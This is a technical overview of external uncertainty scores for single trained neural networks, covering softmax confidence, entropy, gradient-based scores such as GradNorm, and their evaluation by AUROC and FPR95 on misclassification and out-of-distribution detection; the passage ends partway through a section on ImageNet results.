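# Uncertainty scores added to a single trained neural network: gradients, auxiliary networks and distance to the training data

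## What an external uncertainty score is and how it is tested

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning gives each output of a neural network a number for how likely that output is to be wrong or unfounded. A trained classifier already produces such a number, the probability of its predicted class, but that probability is often far too high. The methods that need the most computation train several networks, or run one network many times with random changes, and measure how much the answers differ. Methods that need less computation leave a single trained network unchanged and compute a separate number, called an external uncertainty score, using a gradient, a second trained network or a comparison with stored training data. For example, a hospital could keep its existing image classifier and send the scans with the highest scores to a doctor.

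Most external scores are not probabilities and have no natural scale, so a value of 7 from one method can't be compared with a value of 0.3 from another. Researchers mainly judge a score by whether it ranks inputs with untrustworthy predictions above the rest.

### From an input to a softmax confidence

The hidden layers of a classifier turn an input, such as an image, into a feature vector h, the activations of the last hidden layer. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, z = Wh + b. This gives one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

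pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the largest pₖ, and that largest value is the softmax confidence. A forward pass is one run of an input through all these layers. In a deterministic network the weights stay fixed, so a second forward pass on the same input gives the same probabilities and no new information about how reliable they are.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, and a clear photograph of a cat produces logits of 11 for cat and 8 for dog. The difference is 3, so the confidence is e³/(1 + e³), or about 95%. A photograph of a bird might produce logits of 1 and −2. Both are much lower, but the difference is still 3, so the confidence is still about 95%. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, use the bird to explain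 why a confident output can be worthless. Its features fit the cat class badly and the dog class even worse, so most of the probability goes to cat. They also cite a finding that networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component, can keep growing more confident as an input moves further from the training data.

Low confidence can also mislead. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. The features of both animals may be clear, but the softmax probabilities have to sum to one, so each class gets 50%. This output cannot show that both animals are present. Softmax probabilities also cannot show that a photograph of a cactus contains neither animal.

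*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) attributes high confidence on unfamiliar inputs to the fact that a softmax output is the probability of a class given that the input comes from the training distribution. This conditional probability equals the probability that the input comes from that distribution and belongs to the class, divided by the probability that it comes from that distribution. If those two probabilities are 0.09 and 0.1, the network outputs 0.9, even though the input has only a 10% chance of coming from the training distribution.

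The other common summary of the softmax output is its entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when all classes are equally probable. Two invented inputs, A and B, illustrate both quantities. Each has the feature vector h = (2, 1, 0) and three possible classes.

| | Class probabilities | Softmax confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
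| Input A | 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.095 + 0.186 + 0.105 = 0.386 |
| Input B | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030 |

The maximum entropy for three classes is ln 3, about 1.099, so B's entropy is close to that of a uniform guess. Confidence doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would give the same confidence as B but an entropy of only 0.693.

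A and B in the example must belong to two networks with different output layers, because a fixed output layer turns one h into one set of probabilities. Since A and B share h, any score that uses only h and the same stored training vectors is equal for both, and any difference between them must come from the probabilities.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Gawlikowski and colleagues divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts, data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from information lost when the world is recorded or labelled. A city and a forest may have the same temperature, for example, and more temperature readings will not let a network tell them apart. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, add the examples of handwritten zeros that look like sixes and labelling mistakes.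 Model uncertainty comes from an unsuitable architecture, an unlucky training run, or training data that never covered the input. It is high, for example, when the cat-dog network is given a picture of a bird. More data or a better model could reduce it.

Softmax entropy can serve as an estimate of data uncertainty, but it can miss model uncertainty entirely, as the bird example shows. We also can't tell what caused a high value from the value alone. Input B could be a badly written digit that people would also disagree about, or a clear digit in a style missing from the training set.

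The division between data uncertainty and model uncertainty also depends on the design of the model. Fakour and colleagues reproduce an example in which two classes overlap when the data have a single feature, so data uncertainty is high. Adding a second feature separates the classes but spreads the same number of training examples over a plane instead of a line. This leaves larger empty regions between the examples, where model uncertainty is higher.

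In practice it is hard to show that a score measures only data uncertainty or only model uncertainty. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, checked this with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs an input through the network many times (here 50) with random units switched off. One standard quantity computed from these runs is supposed to capture data uncertainty, and another, the mutual information, is supposed to capture model uncertainty. The mutual information did no better than the first quantity on inputs from new classes, where a measure of model uncertainty should have the advantage.

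Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect measure of model uncertainty would not measure how unfamiliar an input is. As the training data grow without limit, uncertainty about the right weights shrinks to zero, but inputs can still come from classes outside the training data, such as birds. They fitted a probability distribution over the last-layer weights of a classifier with three classes (airplane, dog and truck), and it became worse at detecting inputs outside those classes as they added training data.

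### Internal and external methods

Gawlikowski and colleagues sort methods for estimating uncertainty into four families. Ensembles combine several separately trained networks. Bayesian networks use randomly drawn weights in each forward pass. Test-time augmentation runs altered copies of an input through one network. These three families need several forward passes for each prediction, whereas the fourth uses a single deterministic network. They divide this fourth family into internal and external methods.

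An internal method builds the uncertainty estimate into the network's training. A prior network, for instance, outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. It is trained to make that distribution narrow for familiar inputs and flat for unfamiliar ones. Someone with a finished classifier would have to train a new one to use this method, and the new classifier's predictions would differ from the old one's. An external method works on the finished classifier and leaves its predictions unchanged. Several external methods can also run on the same network without affecting one another.

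The survey lists five works as external. Raghu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the uncertainty of the first network's answers, because they argued that the prediction task biases the uncertainty estimate when one method does both. Ramalho and Miranda also added a network, which uses the density of training data around the input's feature vector to predict whether the main network is right. Oberdiek and colleagues computed their scores from gradients, as did Lee and AlRegib. The work by Hsu and colleagues is a borderline case, because its score comes from two output branches that they trained together with the classifier.

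Gao and colleagues kept the same division in 2024, but they use "post-hoc" only for test-time augmentation, whereas many papers on unfamiliar inputs use it for external scores. Some methods belong partly to both categories. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes one, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which fits a density model to a network's feature vectors, as an external method would, but relies on a constraint during training to keep those vectors informative. The same review repeats a warning that the reliability of such single-network estimates depends on the architecture and on training choices. This applies fully to external scores, which leave the trained network unchanged. If training has led to feature collapse, where unfamiliar inputs get the same feature vectors as familiar ones, no calculation on h can tell them apart.

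Estimating uncertainty with these methods can take more computation than the "one forward pass" that descriptions often mention. Gawlikowski and colleagues allow for two forward passes. A second network needs a forward pass of its own. A gradient method adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers from the output to compute the derivative of a loss with respect to each weight. Over the whole network, this takes at least as much computation as the forward pass. Distance methods add a search or a matrix product. With 512 features and 50,000 stored training images, a plain nearest-neighbour search takes about 26 million multiplications per input and requires keeping all 50,000 vectors in memory. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the feature vector h lies from a class mean in units of the training features' spread. It replaces the search with multiplication by a 512-by-512 matrix,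 which takes about 262,000 multiplications per class.

### Two detection tasks and two figures of merit

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defined the two tests that most of this research still uses. In misclassification detection, every input comes from the training distribution, and the uncertainty score should be higher for the network's wrong answers than for its right ones. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, some inputs come from outside that distribution, such as images of a class absent from the training data, and these should get higher scores than the rest. For a network trained to tell cats from dogs, a photograph of a fox would be near-OOD because it resembles the training data, while a picture of a house number would be far-OOD.

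Both tests use the same two measures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose 20 familiar inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four OOD inputs have scores of 10.5, 18.5, 19.5 and 25. The OOD inputs score higher than 10, 18, 19 and 20 of the familiar inputs, respectively. That puts 67 of the 80 possible pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 67/80, or about 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

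FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar inputs. Here that means accepting 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, so every input with a score of 19 or less is accepted. These include two of the four OOD inputs, which gives an FPR95 of 50%, and a lower value is better. Small changes in scores near the threshold can change the FPR95 a lot. If the OOD score of 18.5 rises to 19.2, the FPR95 drops to 25%, while the AUROC rises only from 0.84 to 0.85. For misclassification detection, the calculation is the same, but right answers replace the familiar inputs and wrong answers replace the OOD inputs.

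An uncertainty score can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. *OpenMix* (2023) reports both for softmax confidence, used to detect a network's errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The AUROC was 0.90, but the threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 43% of the errors. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the AUROC was 0.85 and the FPR95 was 66%.

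Neither figure accounts for how rare the bad inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of the other 9,900 rejects 495 of them. With an FPR95 of 50%, it also rejects 50 of the OOD inputs, so a person reviewing the rejected inputs sees about ten false alarms for each OOD input.

Softmax confidence is the baseline for both tasks and has proved hard to beat. Low confidence counts as high uncertainty, and reversing the sign of a score doesn't change the AUROC if the comparison is reversed too. The experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel show how confidence can be misleading as a number but still useful for ranking. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave higher confidence to real digits that it classified correctly, and the AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.90. Its errors on real digits had an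 average confidence of 86%, and the AUROC for separating them from correct classifications was 0.97. The ranking was much weaker when the unfamiliar data was similar to the training data. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for separating that text from weblogs was only 0.61.

Low numerical precision can make this baseline look worse than it is. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax values to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For one accurate image classifier on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. A new score may therefore outperform the 32-bit baseline only because of this rounding.

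### Why success at one task does not carry over

Suppose a smudged photograph from the training distribution could show either a cat or a dog. An ideal OOD score is low because the input is familiar, but an ideal misclassification score is high because the network may well get it wrong. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the usual OOD test expects a low score for every familiar input, even one the network has misclassified, so a score that flags the error is penalized. They also object that nobody can say exactly which inputs count as familiar. A breed of ape that was missing from the training photographs is still an ape, and if the network labels it correctly, there may be no reason to reject it.

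In their own experiments, which method did better depended on the test images. They measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds and multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. With a vision transformer as the classifier, softmax confidence scored 14.2 on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images and Mahalanobis distance scored 21.4. When the task was to reject images of new classes from another collection, TinyImageNet, Mahalanobis distance did better, with 222 against 255 for softmax. Pictures of house-number digits showed the same pattern. Softmax scored 4.0 and Mahalanobis distance 5.2 on ordinary test images, but softmax scored 147 and Mahalanobis distance 124 when the new inputs were digits held out from training. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, softmax did better on new classes too, with 267 against 360.

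Other comparisons also found that OOD scores are worse than softmax confidence at detecting a classifier's own errors. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), OOD scores that do not use the softmax ranged from about 8 AUROC points below softmax confidence to no better than chance. In *OpenMix*, softmax confidence consistently outperformed four strong OOD methods at this task. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still describes methods tuned for OOD detection as generally poor at detecting errors.

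A score that captures label uncertainty can also fail to detect OOD inputs. Li and colleagues separate label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is right, from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset with a thousand classes, show several objects and have more than one defensible label. Logit-based scores rightly rate these photographs as uncertain, so they barely separate them from true OOD images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got much the same uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet images. Across 14 image classifiers, the average FPR95 of the logit-based scores was above 60%.

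One response is to use a separate score for each job. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if it passes two thresholds, one on an OOD score and one on softmax confidence. They grade the result by F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are correct and on familiar inputs against the share of all familiar inputs that are accepted and correctly classified. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence alone reached 67.4 out of 100 when the test included near-OOD inputs and 57.0 when it included far-OOD ones. Adding the best OOD score in each case raised these to 67.7 and 59.2, so almost all the gain came with far-OOD inputs. These values are optimistic because they use the best thresholds for the test data itself, and under that rule adding a second score can never lower the result.

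A more realistic trial set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as the OOD examples, then tested on handwritten digits. Softmax confidence alone scored 24.4, and the pair of scores together reached 26.0. The pair would have reached 31.9 with thresholds tuned on the digits, so the choice of OOD examples for tuning mattered more than adding a second score.

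## Gradients at the predicted label: the handwriting study of 2018

Softmax confidence uses only a network's final output. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, wanted a score that draws on all the layers, so they computed one from the gradient. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and each step changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to the weights. An input that the network already handles well changes the weights only slightly.

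The correct label is unknown when a network is in use, so Oberdiek and colleagues treated the predicted class as if it were correct. The loss is then the negative log-likelihood of that class, L = −ln c, where c is the softmax confidence. A backward pass computes the gradient of this loss without updating the weights.

The gradient has one entry for every weight, so the study summarized it using the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squares), the minimum, the maximum, the mean, the skewness and the kurtosis. Skewness describes how lopsided the entries are, and kurtosis describes how many extreme values they include. Each summary can cover the whole network or a single layer.

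The 2018 study interprets a large gradient as a sign that the network would have to relearn a lot if its prediction were true, and calls this "re-learning-stress". Even with the network's own prediction as the label, the loss reaches zero only when the predicted class has a probability of 1, so a network that gives its answer a probability of 0.5 would still have to change its weights to become certain. If the network is already certain, the gradient is close to zero even when the answer is wrong.

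### The gradient of the last layer

For the output layer, a short calculation gives the gradient exactly. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, wrote it out. The loss equals ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the logit of the predicted class. Its derivative with respect to the logit zₖ is pₖ − eₖ, where eₖ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features in h plus a constant, so the derivative with respect to the weight that connects feature j to class k is (pₖ − eₖ)hⱼ. For the whole weight matrix, this gives

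∂L/∂W = (p − e)hᵀ

Every entry is a product of one number from p − e and one from h, so the L1 norm of the matrix is the L1 norm of p − e times the L1 norm of h. The predicted class contributes 1 − c to the first factor. The other classes contribute their total probability, which is also 1 − c. The result is

‖∂L/∂W‖₁ = 2(1 − c)‖h‖₁

Inputs A and B from the earlier example both have h = (2, 1, 0), with an L1 norm of 3.

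| | p − e | 2(1 − c) | L1 norm of the gradient | Euclidean norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −0.1, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Input B | −0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.38 |

B's L1 norm is five times A's only because its 1 − c is five times as large. If all inputs had feature vectors of the same length, this score would rank them exactly as softmax confidence does.

The score therefore combines softmax confidence with the L1 norm of h. An input with a confidence of 0.9 and an L1 norm of 18 would score 3.6, which is higher than B's score, even though B's confidence is only 0.5. The extra factor helps if untrustworthy predictions tend to come with long feature vectors, but the derivation doesn't imply that they do. If unfamiliar inputs have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones, it makes the ranking worse.

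The Euclidean norm, like entropy, depends on how the remaining probability is divided, but a less even split raises the norm and lowers entropy. With the same h, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a norm of 1.58, compared with 1.38 for B, but have lower entropy than B.

No version of the score can reliably flag a confident mistake. Suppose the true class of input A is the third, which the network gives a probability of 0.03. The L1 norm would be 2 × 0.97 × 3, or 5.82, with the true label, but it is 0.6 with the predicted label. Ash and colleagues proved that no other label gives a smaller last-layer gradient than the predicted one, so the score is a lower bound on the size of the gradient that the true label would give. Using earlier layers does not remove the problem. Backpropagation multiplies p − e by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights in those layers, so the gradient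 usually shrinks in every layer as confidence approaches 1. The earlier layers could add new information only through those derivatives.

The last-layer score needs no backward pass, since p and h are both available after the forward pass. *Deep Active Learning with Noise Stability* (2022) treats the score's reliance on features and output probabilities alone as a weakness. Ash and colleagues used last-layer gradients for a different purpose, to choose which examples people should label next. Their method, BADGE, favours large gradients, which indicate uncertainty, and gradients that point in different directions, which keeps it from selecting many near-copies of one example. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses BADGE to select TikTok comments for hate speech labelling.

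### Results on digits, letters and noise

Oberdiek and colleagues tested their scores on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters. Their network was small, with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each and an output layer for the ten digits. They trained it on 60,000 digits, kept 20,000 for validation and tested it on 200,000. They repeated this ten times with new random splits and averaged the results. The OOD inputs were 20,000 handwritten letters, CIFAR-10 photographs converted to small grey images, and 20,000 images of uniform random noise.

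The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. The first column compares misclassified digits with correctly classified ones, and the other columns compare OOD inputs with correctly classified digits.

| Score | Errors on digits | Photographs | Letters | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 97.82 | 99.13 | 87.62 | 92.95 |
| Entropy | 97.74 | 99.42 | 88.44 | 93.52 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 97.77 | 98.07 | 87.22 | 90.66 |
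| Euclidean norm of the gradient | 97.78 | 98.34 | 87.27 | 91.05 |
| Largest gradient entry | 97.70 | 98.34 | 86.92 | 87.05 |

The gradient norms and softmax confidence detect errors about equally well, as expected from the last-layer formula. On all three kinds of OOD input, the gradient norms do slightly worse than softmax confidence. The gap is largest on noise but also least certain there, because the softmax result has a standard error of 1.86. The gap on photographs is smaller but clearer. It is 0.79 for the Euclidean norm, and the softmax result has a standard error of 0.11. The mean, skewness and kurtosis separated right from wrong answers too poorly to serve as scores by themselves.

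### Combining the scores in a meta-classifier

Applying a threshold to a single score may discard information if different layers react to different problems. Oberdiek and colleagues therefore trained a meta-classifier, a small second model that estimates from several uncertainty scores whether the first network's answer is right. Its inputs were the entropy and every layer's gradient summaries, but not softmax confidence. They trained it on the validation digits, for which they knew whether each answer was right.

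The best result on letters came from LASSO, a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful inputs to zero. Its AUROC was 89.34, compared with 87.62 for softmax confidence. But entropy, one of its inputs, reaches 88.44 alone, so the gradients account for only about half of the gain. On photographs LASSO scored 99.23, slightly below entropy, and on errors it scored 97.75, slightly below softmax confidence. Without the penalty, logistic regression on the same inputs scored only 85.94 on letters and 80.26 on photographs.

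They also trained a neural meta-classifier with 15 hidden units, first on digits alone and then on digits plus a few OOD images that they labelled as errors. For this experiment they added three OOD sets: Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets; notMNIST, which contains letters in various fonts; and normally distributed noise. The last column combines Omniglot, notMNIST, the photographs and both kinds of noise.

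| Training data or score | Errors on digits | notMNIST | Photographs | Normal noise | All OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 94.59 | 85.90 | 81.19 | 56.09 | 80.55 |
| Digits and 200 uniform noise images | 96.51 | 93.22 | 96.27 | 98.37 | 95.49 |
| The above and 200 photographs | 96.69 | 94.49 | 99.12 | 98.34 | 96.36 |
| The above and 200 Omniglot characters | 96.68 | 94.86 | 99.09 | 98.17 | 96.64 |
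| Softmax confidence | 97.84 | 95.24 | 99.03 | 94.49 | 95.83 |
| Entropy | 97.74 | 95.41 | 99.24 | 94.36 | 96.04 |

Trained on digits alone, the meta-classifier was barely better than chance on normal noise, probably because the only wrong answers in its training data were misread digits. Noise and photographs can produce combinations of gradient values that no digit produces, and the training data had no examples linking such combinations to wrong answers. The 200 noise images, which were easy to generate, added such examples.

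The final result of 96.64 is 0.81 higher than that of softmax confidence, but three of the five sets in that total come from sources that also supplied training examples. A fourth, normal noise, was absent from training but resembles uniform noise. The fifth, notMNIST, closely resembled none of the OOD training images except Omniglot's characters, and the meta-classifier never matched softmax confidence on it. The meta-classifier also remained worse at detecting errors on digits. The gain therefore depends largely on knowing in advance what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect.

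### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, extended the gradient method to individual boxes. The loss of the detector YOLOv3 has three parts, which penalize errors in the box's position and size, in its confidence score and in its class. They differentiated each part with respect to the weights of each of the last two layers, which gives six gradients per box. They then summarized each gradient by its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and the two norms, for a total of 36 numbers per box.

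Replacing the true label with the prediction is harder in object detection than in classification. If one predicted box served as the only correct answer, the loss would penalize every correct box elsewhere in the image. If the loss compared that box only with itself, the position error would be zero. Riedlinger and colleagues instead compare it with its candidate boxes, the overlapping outputs of the same class from which a detector normally keeps only the best. The position gradient therefore reflects how much the candidates differ in position, which class probabilities can't show.

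A meta-classifier made of many small decision trees then estimates whether each box is correct. In the published version of the paper, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2023) tested it on images they had not used to train it. With YOLOv3 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the meta-classifier raised the AUROC from 82.97 for the detector's own score to 88.07. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the AUROC rose from 96.53 to 98.04.

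These gains are much larger than those on handwriting, but most of the improvement on COCO does not require gradients. *MetaDetect* (2020) trains a similar meta-classifier on the detector's outputs, including the discarded boxes, and reached 87.16 in the same comparison. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 forward passes reached 89.04. The gradients did contain some information that the other methods lacked, since adding them to a meta-classifier that combined dropout, an ensemble and MetaDetect raised its result from 91.14 to 91.65.

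Cascade R-CNN, a stronger detector, left less room for improvement. On COCO, its own score had an AUROC of 94.11, compared with 93.97 for the gradient meta-classifier and 94.78 for gradients combined with MetaDetect.

The benefit also depends on how missed pedestrians are weighed against false alarms. In the 2021 experiments, with at most 50 of the 1,152 pedestrians in KITTI's test images missed, YOLOv3's own score produced about 1,200 false alarms and the gradient meta-classifier produced 600 to 700. Dropout did about as well as the meta-classifier. But when both kinds of error counted equally, YOLOv3's own score had the fewest errors in total, around 350.

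Adding last-layer gradient scores slowed YOLOv3 moderately, from 43 to 35 images per second. The speed was 31 images per second with dropout and 9 with an ensemble of five networks.

Riedlinger and colleagues present their features as a measure of epistemic (model) uncertainty, but the evidence for this is limited. They acknowledge that the gradient is large when the class probabilities are spread out, which also happens when an object is inherently ambiguous. In the 2021 version, they cite a survey that found that gradient scores for classifiers correlate strongly with softmax entropy. They did not test objects from unknown classes, because researchers have no settled definition of an OOD input for single boxes.

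Later results are mixed. In an object detection test in *GIT* (2023), gradient information alone did not outperform Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Maag and Riedlinger, 2023) applied the last-layer score to networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. A backward pass for each of a million pixels would take far too long, but none is needed, because the norm of (p − e)hᵀ equals the norm of p − e times the norm of h. Computing the scores this way added about 1% to the running time. The paper's formula omits the predicted class's row of the gradient. This would halve the L1 norm without changing its ranking, but it can change the ranking by other norms.

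For detecting wrongly classified pixels, the measure was how far each score's ranking was from the ideal one, so lower is better. The gradient score was slightly better than softmax confidence with one network (0.0268 against 0.0277) and slightly worse with another (0.0365 against 0.0327). It was clearly better at finding unfamiliar objects in LostAndFound, a set of road images with small obstacles, where its average precision was 64.9%, compared with 52.0% for entropy and 30.1% for softmax confidence. On RoadObstacle21, a similar set with more varied obstacles, it reached 18.8%, below the 20.6% for entropy.

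## Gradients at an artificial label: confounding labels and GradNorm

When a network is confident in a wrong answer, the gradient at its predicted label is almost zero. An artificial label doesn't depend on the network's answer, because it is the same for every input. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) used a label that marks every class as present and expected unfamiliar inputs to have larger gradients. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, used a label that gives every class the same probability and expected smaller gradients instead.

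### The all-ones label

Lee and AlRegib call a label "confounding" if it marks several classes or none, unlike the training labels, which each mark exactly one. Their example is a network trained on dogs and horses that is then given an image with the label "car". If the image shows a dog, the network already has suitable features and only needs to connect them to the new label. If the image is unfamiliar, the network also has to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger.

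In their experiments the label is 1 for every class. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It normally turns each logit into its own probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and these probabilities don't have to sum to one. For C classes, the loss with the all-ones label is

J = −(1/C) Σₖ ln σ(zₖ)

Its derivative with respect to the logit zₖ is −(1 − σ(zₖ))/C, which is close to zero when that logit is high.

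This loss depends on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect softmax. In the earlier example, the logits were 11 and 8 for a clear cat photograph and 1 and −2 for a bird, and softmax confidence was 95% for both. The values of 1 − σ(z) are about 0.00002 and 0.0003 for the cat, but 0.27 and 0.88 for the bird. If the feature vectors have similar lengths, the bird's last-layer gradient is thousands of times larger than the cat's.

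Another network could reverse this order. Logits of 9 and −9 would also be a confident and correct answer for the cat photograph, but the values of 1 − σ(z) would then be about 0.0001 and 0.9999, so the cat would have a slightly larger gradient than the bird. Each network therefore has to be tested to see whether unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients.

Lee and AlRegib checked it with a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The network's gradients were smaller for MNIST test digits than for house numbers and several collections of photographs, and some layers separated the digits from the other images better than others did. This was an easy test, because colour photographs differ greatly from grey digits. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with networks trained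 on more varied images. The gap was smaller for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and smaller still for one trained on ImageNet.

### A detector trained on both kinds of input

Lee and AlRegib compute the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient separately for each set of weights or biases in the network. They feed these norms to a small second network, the detector, instead of applying a threshold to the size of the gradient. The detector can learn that some norms rise for unfamiliar inputs and others fall, so the method doesn't have to assume a direction in advance.

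The detector must be trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For each pair of datasets, Lee and AlRegib collected gradients from the familiar and the unfamiliar test sets, then used 40% for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing. The detector that separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, had therefore already been trained on gradients from many SVHN images, labelled as unfamiliar.

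The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. The Mahalanobis version here combines several layers and slightly alters each input before scoring it.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Gradient detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.30 | 97.10 | 99.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.06 | 99.68 | 93.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 92.79 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
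| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.50 | 95.05 | 99.79 |

The 99.84 result shows that gradients contain enough information to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN, but not that the detector would recognize a source absent from its training data, as it usually must after deployment. Softmax confidence reached 88.30 without any SVHN examples.

Lee and colleagues (2023) still trained a new detector for each OOD source. Their detectors scored 99.90 on SVHN but only 85.78 on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence scored 87.71 on CIFAR-100. The choice of artificial label made little difference on SVHN, where marking only the animal classes, only the vehicle classes or only the few most probable classes gave scores between 99.82 and 99.87. It mattered more on small ImageNet images, where the vehicle label scored 92.07 and the all-ones label 96.88.

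The same paper tested how well a detector transfers to adversarial attacks it has not seen. An adversarial attack deliberately alters an image to make a classifier fail. A detector trained on a single attack reached between 90 and 98 on five other attacks, but only 60.50 on a sixth, called the semantic attack. A detector trained on the semantic attack reached 90.15. Gradient-based detectors can therefore transfer between similar kinds of change, but a detector that does well on several attacks may still do poorly on another.

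Huang and colleagues reran Lee and AlRegib's method on ImageNet with random noise as the only unfamiliar training data. Across four collections of real OOD images, its average FPR95 was 70.15% and its average AUROC was 78.27. Softmax confidence had a worse FPR95 (76.96%) but a slightly better AUROC (79.29), so the method had lost most of its advantage. ImageNet is also a harder dataset than CIFAR-10, so the drop in AUROC from 99.84 isn't entirely due to the lack of real OOD examples in training.

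High sensitivity can also be a drawback. Lee and AlRegib's detector achieved an AUROC of 99.94 in separating clean CIFAR-10 images from images with the mildest level of blur. A classifier may still label many of those blurred images correctly, so rejecting them would discard correct answers. But on traffic signs, the AUROC for the mildest level of noise was 50.20, which is about chance.

### The uniform target

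GradNorm, the method of Huang and colleagues, needs no detector and no OOD examples. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of 1/C, and the softmax output:

D = −(1/C) Σₖ ln pₖ − ln C

This is zero when all classes are equally probable and grows as the probability concentrates on a few. Huang and colleagues expect the network to be confident on a familiar image, so that making its output uniform would take a large change in the weights. They expect the output for an unfamiliar image to be closer to uniform already, so a small gradient norm counts as high uncertainty.

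The signs differ because the two artificial labels correspond to different outputs. A network that can't classify an image should output a nearly uniform distribution, so the gradient for the uniform target should be small. The all-ones label corresponds to high logits in every class, so its gradient is larger if an unfamiliar image produces low logits, as it may.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, treat the two losses as identical and the two intuitions as contradictory. The losses would be identical, apart from a constant, if Lee and AlRegib had applied binary cross-entropy to softmax probabilities, but they describe a loss between the logits and the label, which normally implies a sigmoid for each class.

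Papers differ on the sign of GradNorm. *DAVIS* (2026) gives the original version, in which a larger norm means a more familiar input, while *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes larger norms as typical of OOD inputs. Using the wrong sign would reduce an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.14.

### Results on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The OOD images came from four collections, limited to classes that are not in ImageNet: plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-up textures.

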